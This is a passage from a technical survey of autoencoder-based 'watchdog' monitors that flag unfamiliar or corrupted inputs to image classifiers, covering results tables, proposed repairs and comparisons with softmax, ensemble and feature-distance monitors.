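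Ambiguous images are rare in standard image datasets. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images for which a classifier's softmax probabilities were most evenly spread, and found only 18 they considered possibly ambiguous. They therefore built a generator that uses an autoencoder's latent space to produce images between two classes. They then tested 16 monitors, including a variational autoencoder and the classifier's highest softmax probability. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four classifier designs, with five training runs each.

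| Test images | Digits, autoencoder | Digits, softmax | Clothing, autoencoder | Clothing, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Corrupted | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| From the other collection | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The softmax is good at finding ambiguous images because the classifier gives each of the two likely labels a probability near 50%. The autoencoder is barely better than guessing, as intended, because the researchers put ambiguous images in its training data to make them familiar, so it should reconstruct them well. An autoencoder trained only on clear digits might flag more of them, but it might also miss them, since decoders can produce mixtures of two classes without training on any, like the cross between a 0 and a 1 that Bouman and Heskes found.

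The last row again shows the effect of simplicity. An autoencoder trained on digits distinguished clothing from digits perfectly, while one trained on clothing did no better than chance. Earlier tests of the second pairing had given widely different results.

The corruptions in these tests imitate accidents, and reconstruction detectors have failed against attackers who took the detector into account.

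### Classifying the copy as well

In *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, Kühne, März and Gühmann (2021) classify both the input and its autoencoder reconstruction, and accept the label only if the two results agree. The method needs no threshold on reconstruction error and works with an existing classifier.

They tested it on MNIST digits with random noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the classifier still labelled 91% of the digits correctly. An ordinary threshold that accepted 90% of clean training digits flagged every noisy one, so it threw away all those correct labels. Comparing the two answers kept most of them:

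| Noise | Wrong labels, no monitor | Digits accepted | Wrong labels among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 88.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 85.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.0% | 77.3% | 1.4% |

The watchdog still rejects many correct labels. At the highest noise level, the classifier had labeled about two thirds of the rejected digits correctly but then gave the autoencoder's copy a different label.

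The method can also accept a wrong label in two ways. The classifier can give the input and its copy the same wrong label by chance, so the researchers used only tasks with at least six classes. And if the autoencoder copies an unfamiliar input almost perfectly, the classifier will almost certainly give the input and the copy the same label. A house number copied by an autoencoder trained on photographs would pass this test as easily as it passes a threshold on reconstruction error.

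The method did badly in a test on three-channel recordings of hand gestures. The researchers reversed one channel in time, so that its values were individually normal but no longer matched the other two. The method accepted 53% of the altered recordings, and more than half of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 14% for unaltered recordings.

### Slow sensor drift

Kühne and colleagues mention sensor drift as a reason for monitoring a network, but they didn't test it. Their closest test used a network that estimates a temperature inside a simulated exhaust catalyst. Since a temperature has no classes to compare, they predicted the network's error by taking the difference between its estimates for the input and for the autoencoder's copy of it, then multiplying by 1.16. On normal data, the prediction was off by 0.63 degrees on average. Noise of 10 degrees in one input raised this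 only to 0.67, but delaying the same input by two seconds doubled it to 1.26, even though the delayed values were all plausible temperatures.

Drift is difficult to detect for a similar reason. Suppose two thermometers normally agree, and a linear autoencoder has learned the line on which their readings are equal. If one of them starts to read $d$ degrees too high, the error norm is $d/\sqrt{2}$. With a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.1 degrees a week, the alarm comes in week 15, when the thermometer is 1.5 degrees off. The classifier may have been making mistakes for months by then. If both thermometers drift by the same amount, their readings stay on the line and the autoencoder does not detect the drift.

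Averages reveal drift earlier than single readings do. An engineer can compare each week's average error with the average on the original validation data, and investigate a steady rise long before any reading crosses the threshold. The original data should stay as the reference, because a threshold recalculated every month from recent readings will rise along with the drift.

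## Strengthening a watchdog that misses too much

The smallest repair is to keep the trained autoencoder and also check the latent code, which an ordinary watchdog uses only to reconstruct the image. This check can catch an image that the autoencoder reconstructs well but whose code is unlike that of any training image.

### Scoring the code as well as the copy

Denouden and colleagues measure how far a code $z$ lies from the average training code $\mu$ using the Mahalanobis distance:

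$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training codes. For a code of one number, $D_M$ is the number of standard deviations between the code and the average. For longer codes, deviations count more in directions where familiar codes vary little. The watchdog's score is the sum of $D_M$ and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on held-out familiar images so that neither dominates.

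Measuring how far an input's code is from the average can catch inputs that reconstruction error misses, and vice versa. In the earlier example, the autoencoder maps every point to the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the training data is spread evenly between those two points. It copies (5, 5) perfectly, but the code of (5, 5) is 15.6 standard deviations from the average, while no training point's code is more than 1.7 away. The code of (0, 1) is exactly average, but its reconstruction error is 0.71.

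Denouden and colleagues tested this by treating one digit at a time as familiar. At the code widths that worked best for reconstruction error, adding the code distance improved the AUROC for eight of the ten digits and raised the average from 0.917 to 0.928. For the 8s, the false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 99.8% to 62.5%, which is still far too high to use. For the 5s, the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The network for the 5s had a code of only two numbers, and the combined score also did worse for the 2s at that width.

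The gain was much larger when the bottleneck was wider than it should have been. These are the AUROCs with 2 as the familiar digit:

| Bottleneck width | Error alone | Error and code distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |

A score that works about equally well at widths from 8 to 64 is valuable because an engineer without unfamiliar images to test on can't find the best width for reconstruction error. At a width of 512, using the distance makes detection worse, perhaps because about 5,000 images of one digit are too few to estimate such a large covariance matrix.

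The formula assumes that familiar codes form a single cloud, but the codes of a classifier's training data usually form several. Suppose the codes of 4s lie around −3 and those of 7s around 3. The average code is then 0, so a mixture of a 4 and a 7 with a code of 0 would look more typical than real 4s and 7s. Denouden and colleagues left the case of several familiar classes to future work. One remedy is to calculate an average for each class and use the distance to the nearest. Even then, the score can't catch an unfamiliar image with both a familiar code and a good copy, which may describe many 9s when the familiar digits are 4, 5 and 7.

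The extra computation is tiny. For a 16-number code, the watchdog stores 16 averages and a 16 by 16 matrix, and needs a few hundred multiplications per image.

### A second network for the images that pass

The cascade watchdog of Amigo and colleagues also leaves the autoencoder unchanged. It adds a second network, as the traffic-sign watchdog does, to check the images the autoencoder has accepted. This second network is an ordinary classifier with two classes, digit and non-digit. It needs non-digits to train on, and the watchdog's designer is assumed to have none, so a third network, the generator, makes them.

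The generator has the same layout as the autoencoder. It takes over the trained encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and trains a new decoder. It therefore turns the code of a real digit into a distorted image. Let $x$ be the digit, $g$ the generated image, $\hat{g}$ the autoencoder's copy of $g$, and $e$ the error between two images. The generator's loss is the average of four parts:

$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(|t - e(x,g)| + \max(0,\, e(x,g) - t) + |t - e(g,\hat{g})| + \max(0,\, e(g,\hat{g}) - t)\Big)$$

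The first two parts keep the image at a distance of about $t$ from its own digit, which prevents the generator from producing the same image every time. The other two keep the autoencoder's error on the image near $t$. An error above $t$ counts in both of these parts, so overshooting is penalized twice as much as undershooting. Amigo and colleagues call the generator a generative adversarial network (GAN), although the autoencoder stays fixed here, whereas a GAN trains two networks against each other.

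The value of $t$ needs to be chosen carefully because it is on a different scale from the alarm threshold. The threshold is 5, but a $t$ of 0.2 produced images with an autoencoder error of about 5.25, and the generator broke down at a $t$ of around 0.3. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the program probably used the true RMSE for $t$ and the error norm for the alarm. A $t$ of 0.2 would then correspond to an error norm of 28 × 0.2 = 5.6, which is close to 5.25.

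In a grid search, a $t$ of 0.1375 gave the best final results, and the images it produced had an average autoencoder error of 4.14. Most of them would probably pass the first stage, which makes them suitable for training the second. But the paper mentions no unfamiliar images apart from the clothing used in the test, so the test set may have influenced the choice of $t$.

Amigo and colleagues kept the autoencoder that had missed 653 of 10,000 clothing images and trained the generator and the second classifier from scratch ten times. Each time, they used 50,000 digits and one generated image per digit. The second classifier accepts an image only if its certainty that the image is a digit reaches a chosen level. The table gives averages ± standard deviations across the ten runs, and its last column combines the two stages.

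| Certainty required | Caught among the 653 missed | Digits flagged by second stage | Clothing caught by both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39.8% ± 9.4 | 0% | 96.1% |
| 99.99% | 56.4% ± 16.0 | 0.03% ± 0.06 | 97.2% |
| 99.9999% | 69.9% ± 16.7 | 0.8% ± 1.3 | 98.0% |
| 100% | 77.0% ± 15.1 | 3.0% ± 4.9 | 98.5% |

The runs vary widely, which matters little for detection because 15% of 653 images is only about 1% of all the clothing. False alarms are a bigger worry, because with an average of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 4.9, at least one of the ten runs must have flagged 10% of the digits or more.

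The strictest setting would rarely be worth using. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it catches two or three more of them than the 90% setting but adds about 3,000 false alarms. The 90% setting catches two or three more than the autoencoder alone and, in this test, added no false alarms.

Amigo and colleagues don't report how many digits the autoencoder flags at a threshold of 5, so the false alarm rate of the whole cascade is unknown. On its own, the second stage can only add alarms, though they write that it reduces false alarms as well as misses. False alarms would fall if the engineer also raised the first threshold, as the paper suggests, but the experiment kept it at 5. They also don't compare the cascade with a single autoencoder at a lower threshold, which is simpler and might have caught many of the 653 images too.

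The generator starts from the codes of real digits and stays close to them, so its images don't cover blind spots far from the training data. It also depends on one particular autoencoder, so an engineer who retrains the autoencoder should also retrain the other two networks.

### Training against the images that are too easy

To raise the error on unfamiliar inputs, Yoon and colleagues changed the training itself. Their normalized autoencoder treats a low error as a high probability:

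$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\, e^{-\ell(x)/T}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the reconstruction error, $T$ is a constant, and $\Omega$ makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. Training maximizes the probability of the training images. Because the total is fixed, a low error on blank images leaves less probability for the digits.

Calculating $\Omega$ would mean going through every possible image. Training avoids this by drawing samples from $p$, which are mostly images that the autoencoder currently copies well. Each step then lowers the average error on real images and raises it on the samples. If the autoencoder copies some kind of non-digit well, the sampling should eventually find it, and training will raise its error. Once the samples resemble the training data, the two effects cancel out.

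The results are the strongest of any repair that keeps plain reconstruction error as the score:

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Ordinary AUROC | Normalized AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits | The tenth (average of ten) | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| All digits except 1 | 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.655 | 0.887 |
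| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 0.650 | 0.819 |

The house numbers and grey images now get higher errors than most familiar photographs, so the method corrects the reversals as well as the weak results. Yoon and colleagues chose the settings for the photograph networks using MNIST digits as unfamiliar images. MNIST digits are also simple pictures, so this choice may have helped with the house numbers and grey images.

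The results depend on where the sampling starts. A common shortcut starts at training images and takes only a few steps, so it never reaches distant blind spots. Its average for missing digits was 0.679, no better than ordinary training. The successful version uses the search for blind spots described earlier, which starts among the codes. Training is much slower because every update needs a new search. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network also had to train as an ordinary autoencoder first. Once trained, the watchdog runs at the same speed as before.

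The training can also go wrong because of its loss, which is the average error on training data minus the average error on samples. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* shows that the network can keep lowering this loss by raising the error on the samples without limit. In the paper's test on particle jets, both errors began to grow out of control after about 275 passes through the data. A modified loss that penalizes any difference between the two averages prevented this, but the AUROC began to fall after about 4,000 passes. The region of low error had spread beyond the training data while the two averages stayed equal.

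The physicists therefore used the Wasserstein distance to compare the positions of the samples with those of the training data. This is the smallest average distance that points have to move to turn one set into the other. If the training data are 1, 2 and 3 and the samples are 1, 2 and 6, the samples have to move by 0, 0 and 3, so the distance is 1. It is above zero even if the autoencoder reconstructs all six points equally well.

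In the jet experiment, this distance rose just as detection began to decline. An engineer can therefore use it to decide when to stop training without needing unfamiliar data, which was not possible with the reconstruction error. The physicists then trained a network to minimize the distance directly. Training was stable, and the lowest distance on held-out data coincided with the best detection. The network worked even when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it didn't need a bottleneck. It also detected unfamiliar jets when the familiar and unfamiliar types were swapped, which an ordinary autoencoder could not do.

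Calculating the Wasserstein distance takes about 90% of the training time and can make training ten times slower than for a normalized autoencoder, though the finished network runs at the usual speed. A bigger concern is that the method may not work for images. Each jet was a list of only eight numbers, and estimates of the distance get less accurate as inputs contain more numbers. Even with eight, halving the estimate's error can take 256 times as many samples. The paper suggests an approximation that avoids this problem but doesn't test it.

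### Limiting the copy to stored examples

The memory autoencoder restricts what the decoder can receive. For each new image, a memory module finds the stored codes most similar to the image's own code and passes a combination of them to the decoder.

As Yoon and colleagues point out, the same restriction can raise the error on familiar images, because the network copies new variations less well. In the figures collected by Yamaç and colleagues, this drawback often seems to outweigh the benefit. With one familiar class at a time, the average AUROC on digits was 0.952 with a memory and 0.947 for a plain autoencoder. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 0.585 with a memory and 0.690 for a plain autoencoder. The comparison is rough because the networks may have differed in other ways, but it gives no reason to expect a memory to help with photographs.

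### Push and pull

Yamaç and colleagues instead show the network what it should refuse to copy. Their method, push and pull, makes an altered version $\tilde{x}$ of each training image $x$, and the network produces a copy $\hat{x}$ of the altered version. With $d$ as the distance between two images, the extra loss is

$$d(\hat{x}, x) + \max\big(0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{x}, x) - d(\hat{x}, \tilde{x})\big)$$

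The first term pulls the copy towards the original, and the second pushes it away from the altered version. If the alteration has a size of 2 and $\alpha$ is 1, a network that copies the altered image perfectly has a loss of 2 + 2 = 4. If the network restores the original instead, the loss is zero and the altered image gets a reconstruction error of 2. Training still includes the ordinary loss on unaltered images, so that the network keeps copying them well.

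If $\alpha$ is zero, only the pull remains, and the result is a denoising autoencoder, an older design that learns to repair damaged images. Comparing it with the full method shows how much the push adds. In tests with one familiar digit at a time, the average AUROC was 0.947 for ordinary training, 0.985 with the pull alone and 0.994 with both, so most of the gain came from the pull. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.690, 0.693 and 0.713. The total gain there was small, and most of it came from the push.

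The most impressive results are for the degraded photographs that had defeated the plain autoencoder. These are average AUROCs for networks of the same size:

| Degradation | Ordinary training | Push and pull | Similar alterations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.889 | Yes |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.946 | No |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.967 | No |
| All 16 test settings | 0.504 | 0.929 | |

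The training alterations were artificial blur of several kinds, reduced resolution, sensor noise and JPEG compression. The blurred test images came from averaging successive video frames, so their blur was more realistic than the training versions but not a new kind of damage. The rain and underwater scenes did contain new kinds of damage, which suggests that the network learned something more general than the alterations it was trained on.

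Those two results may be too high, however, because the clean images used for comparison were finely detailed. On one set of blurred pictures, the AUROC was 0.998 against the detailed images but 0.947 against clean versions of the same scenes.

Push and pull made the watchdog worse at detecting the mildest of five blur levels, where the AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.608, but raised the AUROC at the strongest level from 0.572 to over 0.99. This may be acceptable if the classifier still classifies slightly blurred images correctly. The network also reconstructed sharp images less accurately, with an RMSE of about 0.007 instead of 0.0007, but its error on strongly blurred images rose to 0.030.

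The choice of alterations matters because the method only guarantees a high error near the altered images it has trained on. The AUROC rose only from 0.893 to 0.897 when the familiar digits were 4, 5 and 7 and the alteration was random noise. Noisy digits probably teach the network little about the shape of a 1 or a 9. For the tests with one familiar digit, Yamaç and colleagues cut out patches, rotated them and pasted them back in, which changes the digit's shape. An engineer also has to avoid alterations that the classifier should tolerate, or the watchdog will learn to reject usable images.

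Adding the second small autoencoder between the encoder and decoder raised the average on degraded photographs from 0.929 to 0.941. It also doubled the number of weights, from 0.83 million to 1.67 million.

### Masked images and diffusion models

Masked training hides parts of each image and has the network fill them in from the rest. This is meant to make the network fill the gaps in an unfamiliar image with familiar content, producing a visible mismatch. In Yamaç and colleagues' test with the digits 4, 5 and 7, masking alone lowered the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.881. Adding it to their best combination of other methods raised the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.929. Masking seems to help little, at least on small digit images.

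A diffusion model can replace the autoencoder. The watchdog adds noise to the image, uses the model to remove it, and compares the result with the original. The noise acts like a bottleneck, because more noise leaves less of the original and the model has to fill in more from what it learned in training. Graham and colleagues proposed using several noise levels so that the engineer doesn't have to choose a single bottleneck width.

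Removing noise at several noise levels makes the watchdog slower. With ten levels and 50 steps at each, it runs a network 500 times per image, whereas an autoencoder runs once. That delay might be acceptable for medical scans but hardly for a car's camera.

### Copying features instead of pixels

The most far-reaching change is to have the watchdog reconstruct the classifier's features instead of the image. A classifier turns each image into a list of features before it computes its scores, and reconstructing that list reduces the influence of the background.

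The simplest version needs no training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the weights of the classifier's last layer, which hold one list of numbers for each class. A standard decomposition finds the main directions along which these lists vary, and the method keeps enough of them to account for about 90% of the total. If $U$ holds the kept directions and the feature list $z$ has a length of 1, the copy is $UU^\top z$. As for the linear autoencoder, Pythagoras gives the error:

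$$\lVert z - UU^\top z \rVert^2 = 1 - \lVert U^\top z \rVert^2$$

The program therefore only has to calculate the length of $U^\top z$ and raise an alarm when it is too short. Anyone who rebuilds the method should check the scaling, because the printed algorithm scales the features to length 1 but then appears to score the unscaled ones, for which a short $U^\top z$ doesn't always mean a high error.

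The AUROC was 0.990 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, a pair on which ordinary autoencoders had scored between 0.03 and 0.18. Much of the improvement comes from the classifier, however, since its highest softmax probability alone scored 0.956. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average over five unfamiliar sets was 0.893, compared with 0.870 for the best earlier method and 0.820 for the softmax probability. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 42% of unfamiliar ones.

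Wang and colleagues found that the method took about 0.012 milliseconds per image and used 12 MiB of memory on one graphics card. A common alternative, comparing an image's features with those of all the training images, took 8.26 milliseconds and used 20 GiB. But the method needs access to the classifier's features and weights, which a supplier may not provide. It also can't detect anything in the image that the classifier's earlier layers have discarded.

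A watchdog can take its features from a separate, general-purpose vision network instead. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, did this for microscope images, chest X-rays and skin lesions, and trained a small autoencoder to copy the features through a bottleneck of 128 numbers. It had an average AUROC of 0.816 when scored by ordinary squared error, worse than the 0.850 of a linear method based on PCA. The main problem was the squared-error score, which ignores that the autoencoder copied some combinations of features far more reliably than others.

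Their remedy is to use the Mahalanobis distance again, this time on the difference $r = z - \hat{z}$ between the features and their copy:

$$S = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$$

Now $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these differences for familiar images. Suppose the differences have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A difference of 2 in the first direction is ordinary and scores 1, while a difference of 0.5 in the second is highly unusual and scores 25. Squared error would rank them in the reverse order, with scores of 4 and 0.25.

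The new score raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860 without any change to the autoencoder. The result for skin lesions rose only from 0.509 to 0.592, so that watchdog was still close to guessing even with good features and a better score. Di Salvo and colleagues had only 1,535 training images for that task. An engineer who uses this design has to run both the classifier and the vision network on every image, and the vision network will usually be much larger than the autoencoder.

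Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drop the reconstruction error altogether. They train a sparse autoencoder, in which only a few numbers in each code can be nonzero, on the features from each of several layers of a trained classifier. They then discard the decoders and compare a new image's codes with the average codes of the class that the classifier chose. The method raises an alarm if the average similarity is too low.

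With ImageNet as the familiar data and eight sets of new classes or subjects as the unfamiliar data, the method had an average AUROC of 0.924 on a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. The best of seven other methods averaged 0.894. On ResNet-50, an older type, the averages were 0.896 and 0.893. On the hardest set, the ResNet version had an AUROC of 0.643, while using the classifier's highest raw score gave 0.725.

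Using several layers helped on every unfamiliar set, because different inputs stand out at different depths. Close-up textures and corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while one set of new object classes was easiest to detect in the last layer. The sparse codes can also help explain an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues took the training pictures with the highest value for each number in the code and had a language model that can read images describe what those pictures had in common. An engineer can then see which visual features an unfamiliar input activated.

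## Deciding between a watchdog and other monitors

Some of the repaired watchdogs use the classifier's own features. An engineer who can access those features also has four common ways to monitor the classifier without an autoencoder.

The simplest monitor flags an image when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. It needs only the probabilities that the classifier already calculates, but the classifier can be overconfident about unfamiliar images. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 clothing images to a digit classifier, it labelled about 4,000 of them with a probability of at least 95%. Dividing the raw scores by 3 before the softmax, and then rejecting images with a top probability below 60%, removed many of the clothing images without harming performance on digits.

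Another monitor compares an image's values in one of the classifier's hidden layers with those of the training images. It can measure the Mahalanobis distance to the average of the chosen class, which requires labelled training images but little computation. Alternatively, it can measure the distance to the nearest training images, which requires no labels but may require searching the whole training set for every new image.

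An ensemble is a group of networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Five networks trained on digits might all label a clear 7 correctly but label a jacket 8, 3, 8, 0 and 5, and the system flags the jacket because the labels disagree. The engineer has to train every network on labelled images, and the system has to run them all. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training by running one network many times with different neurons switched off at random, which requires access to the network's layers.

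The last alternative checks which neurons are active. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and familiar images produce only the on-off patterns 1010, 1011 and 0110. A new image with the pattern 0101 differs from the nearest of these in two places, so a monitor that tolerates one difference flags it. A related check records each neuron's lowest and highest values in training and flags anything outside that range. It can miss odd combinations, such as a high value in one neuron and a low value in another when the two normally rise together. *TRIM* (2026) uses activation statistics to monitor networks that find objects in laser-scanner data.

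| Monitor | Access to the classifier | Extra labels | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Output probabilities | None | One comparison |
| Feature distance | A hidden layer | For class averages | A small calculation, or a search of the training set |
| Ensemble | None, but replaces or duplicates it | For training every network | One pass per added network |
| Neuron activations | A hidden layer | None | A lookup |
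| Autoencoder | None | None | One pass |

### Screening images before a remote model

Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed six earlier comparisons of monitors and found that no technique was consistently best. Ensembles often did best, and the classifier's top probability was often good enough. Autoencoders did well when the familiar images had few features, but with richer training data they learned to reconstruct unfamiliar images too.

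The monitors are easier to rank by how much computation they need. Reading the classifier's top probability takes almost none, an autoencoder adds one pass through a network, and ensembles and dropout need several passes.

Weiss and Tonella use monitors to save money as well as to catch errors. A small classifier runs on the user's device, and the system accepts its label if the top probability is high enough. Otherwise, the device sends the image to a large remote model, which may charge for each request. A second monitor checks the remote model's confidence, and the system gives a warning if that confidence is also low.

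On ImageNet, the small model labelled 67.8% of images correctly and the large one 85.2%. Sending about 60% of the images to the large model gave nearly the same accuracy as sending all of them. The paper's example is a wildlife camera that takes a picture every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day. Sending only 60% of those pictures to the large model would avoid about 2,300 remote requests a day.

An autoencoder could take over the second check and reject images before the device sends a paid request. Weiss and Tonella advise against this because it would burden a small device, miss ambiguous images and require the remote model's training data, which the provider may not share. Their experiments used only the models' confidence, so this advice is based on earlier work.

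### Direct comparisons on images

That earlier work includes the test of 16 monitors by Weiss and colleagues. Comparing more of those monitors with the autoencoder shows what an engineer gains by using the classifier's internals. The figures are AUROCs. The feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance to the class the classifier chose, and the ensemble has 20 networks.

| Monitor | Ambiguous digits | Attacked digits | Clothing (digits familiar) | Digits (clothing familiar) |
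|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble | 0.97 | – | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Feature distance | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Feature distance did almost as well as the autoencoder on clothing, and it kept working when the collections swapped roles. Using both the top probability and the feature distance gives an engineer a good monitor for every column of the table, with little overhead. The attacks tested were standard ones aimed at the classifier, not at its monitors.

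Results from driving tests are more mixed. In 2019, Stocco, Calzana and their colleagues found that SelfOracle, their autoencoder watchdog, predicted 77% of crashes and road departures, compared with 32% for an earlier monitor called DeepRoad at a similar false alarm rate. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared SelfOracle with stronger monitors, using recordings of simulated drives with 265 failures. Some drives took place in extreme conditions such as darkness with snow, others in milder rain, fog or snow, and a third group in sunny weather but with a faulty driving network.

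The table gives F3 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, weighting the detection rate much more heavily. A perfect score is 1.

| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Faulty network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 12.8 ms |
| 5 networks | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 2.5 ms |
| 10 networks | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | under 5 ms |
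| 50 networks | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 13.6 ms |

The autoencoder beat the two smaller ensembles in extreme conditions, where 72% of its alarms were correct, compared with 42% of theirs. It did worst when the weather was familiar and the driving network was at fault, as one would expect of a monitor that checks only the images.

Grewal and colleagues say the ensembles succeeded because they had access to the driving network's internals. But the researchers trained separate, fault-free networks for the ensembles and ran them on existing recordings, so the ensembles seem to have reacted to images taken from a badly placed car rather than to the fault itself. The researchers also set each monitor's threshold to the value that worked best in the test, so all the scores may be optimistic.

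The speed advantage of five networks over one autoencoder may not hold for larger classifiers. These driving networks take up only 4.7 MB each, and five copies of a large image classifier would be much slower. The autoencoder's program used 27.6 GB of memory, compared with 1.37 GB for the 50 networks, but the autoencoder's weights can hardly account for that, so the figure probably reflects how the program was written. Sharing the classifier's first layers would save some time, as it did in the Baylor test, but only if the engineer has access to those layers.

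Recent medical comparisons suggest that the choice of features can matter more than the choice of score. In tests by Di Salvo and colleagues, the feature autoencoder with its ordinary squared-error score had an average AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.558 for the top probability, 0.838 for the distance to the nearest training images and 0.853 for the Mahalanobis distance. On microscope images of other cancers and species, the nearest-image distance scored 0.801. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the benchmark that supplied those images, reports only 0.616 for the same kind of score. Di Salvo and colleagues took their features from a general-purpose vision network, which probably explains most of the difference. In *OpenMIBOOD*, combining Mahalanobis distances from several layers raised the AUROC from 0.632 to 0.918.

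Methods that reconstruct pixels are at a disadvantage on subtle new classes of photograph, even when they use much stronger models than an autoencoder. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares a detector that works on features with diffusion models that work on pixels. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar data, the feature detector scored 0.942 and the best pixel method 0.880. The two collections share so much visual structure that a model trained on one can reconstruct the other. But when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and images of house numbers were the unfamiliar data, three pixel methods beat the feature detector, scoring between 0.945 and 0.985.

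### Rankings that change with the test

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors on an engineer's own classifier. The engineer supplies the classifier and familiar images. The tool makes some unfamiliar images by altering the familiar ones, and the engineer can add other collections. The tool then searches for the monitor settings that best meet a stated goal, such as catching as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones.

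These are AUROCs for three of the monitors on a digit classifier, without tuning. GradNorm is a score based on the size of the gradients the network would use in training.

| Unfamiliar images | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Increased contrast | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Inverted colours | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotated | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
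| Japanese characters | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noise but among the worst on inverted digits, so an engineer who tested only with noise would have picked it.

Some of the other published scores may be reversed. The classifier's highest raw score and its "energy", a smoothed version of it, should rank images almost identically, but their AUROCs add up to 1.00 for all five kinds of image, as would happen if the program read one of two equivalent scores backwards. Users should check the direction of each score before relying on the tool. None of the 19 monitors is an autoencoder, so comparing a watchdog with them requires adding it in Python.

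*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, includes an autoencoder but tests it on the states of a simulated lunar lander rather than on images. Each state is made of eight numbers, such as height, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. The autoencoder came fifth, with an average AUROC of 0.705, and was not the best detector for any fault. The highest average, 0.874, came from a group of networks that predict the lander's next state from its present state and engine command.

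Prediction helps with some of the faults because they appear only in the sequence of states. For example, if a sensor reports every state a few steps late, each reported state is ordinary, so a watchdog that examines one state or one video frame at a time can't detect the fault.

The winner also took longer to raise alarms, averaging 272 steps out of a possible 334, compared with 130 for the autoencoder. It was slow because its threshold was the highest error in held-out normal data.

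### Where a watchdog fits

A watchdog makes the most sense when the images come from a narrow and stable source, such as a single fixed camera. The autoencoder then has few features to learn, and most unfamiliar images will be more complicated than the familiar ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* says that monitoring the input works when the operating conditions are clearly defined and the classifier is reliable within them.

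A closed classifier is another reason to choose a watchdog. If a supplier's system returns only a label, an engineer can't use feature distances, activation checks or the top probability. An ensemble remains possible, but it needs labelled images. The autoencoder can train on unlabelled pictures of normal operation, which also suits an engineer who has no examples of what may go wrong. The drawback, as the survey points out, is that two separate networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder may then copy an image well even though the classifier can't handle it.

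A watchdog is a poor fit for varied natural photographs, because an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct thousands of textures can reconstruct most new pictures too. It also suits subtle new classes poorly, for the same reason that CIFAR-100 was hard for the pixel methods. If the main need is to catch wrong labels on familiar images, another monitor is a better choice, because a watchdog is designed to flag unfamiliar ones.

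An engineer can also combine monitors. Orglmeister and colleagues got their best result on the commuter-train pictures by adding a perceptual reconstruction error to the top probability, and they report that the error helped to catch images the classifier had labelled with too much confidence. But if either monitor can raise an alarm, two monitors with false-alarm rates of 1% each can flag up to 2% of familiar images.

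### A factory camera and a photo service

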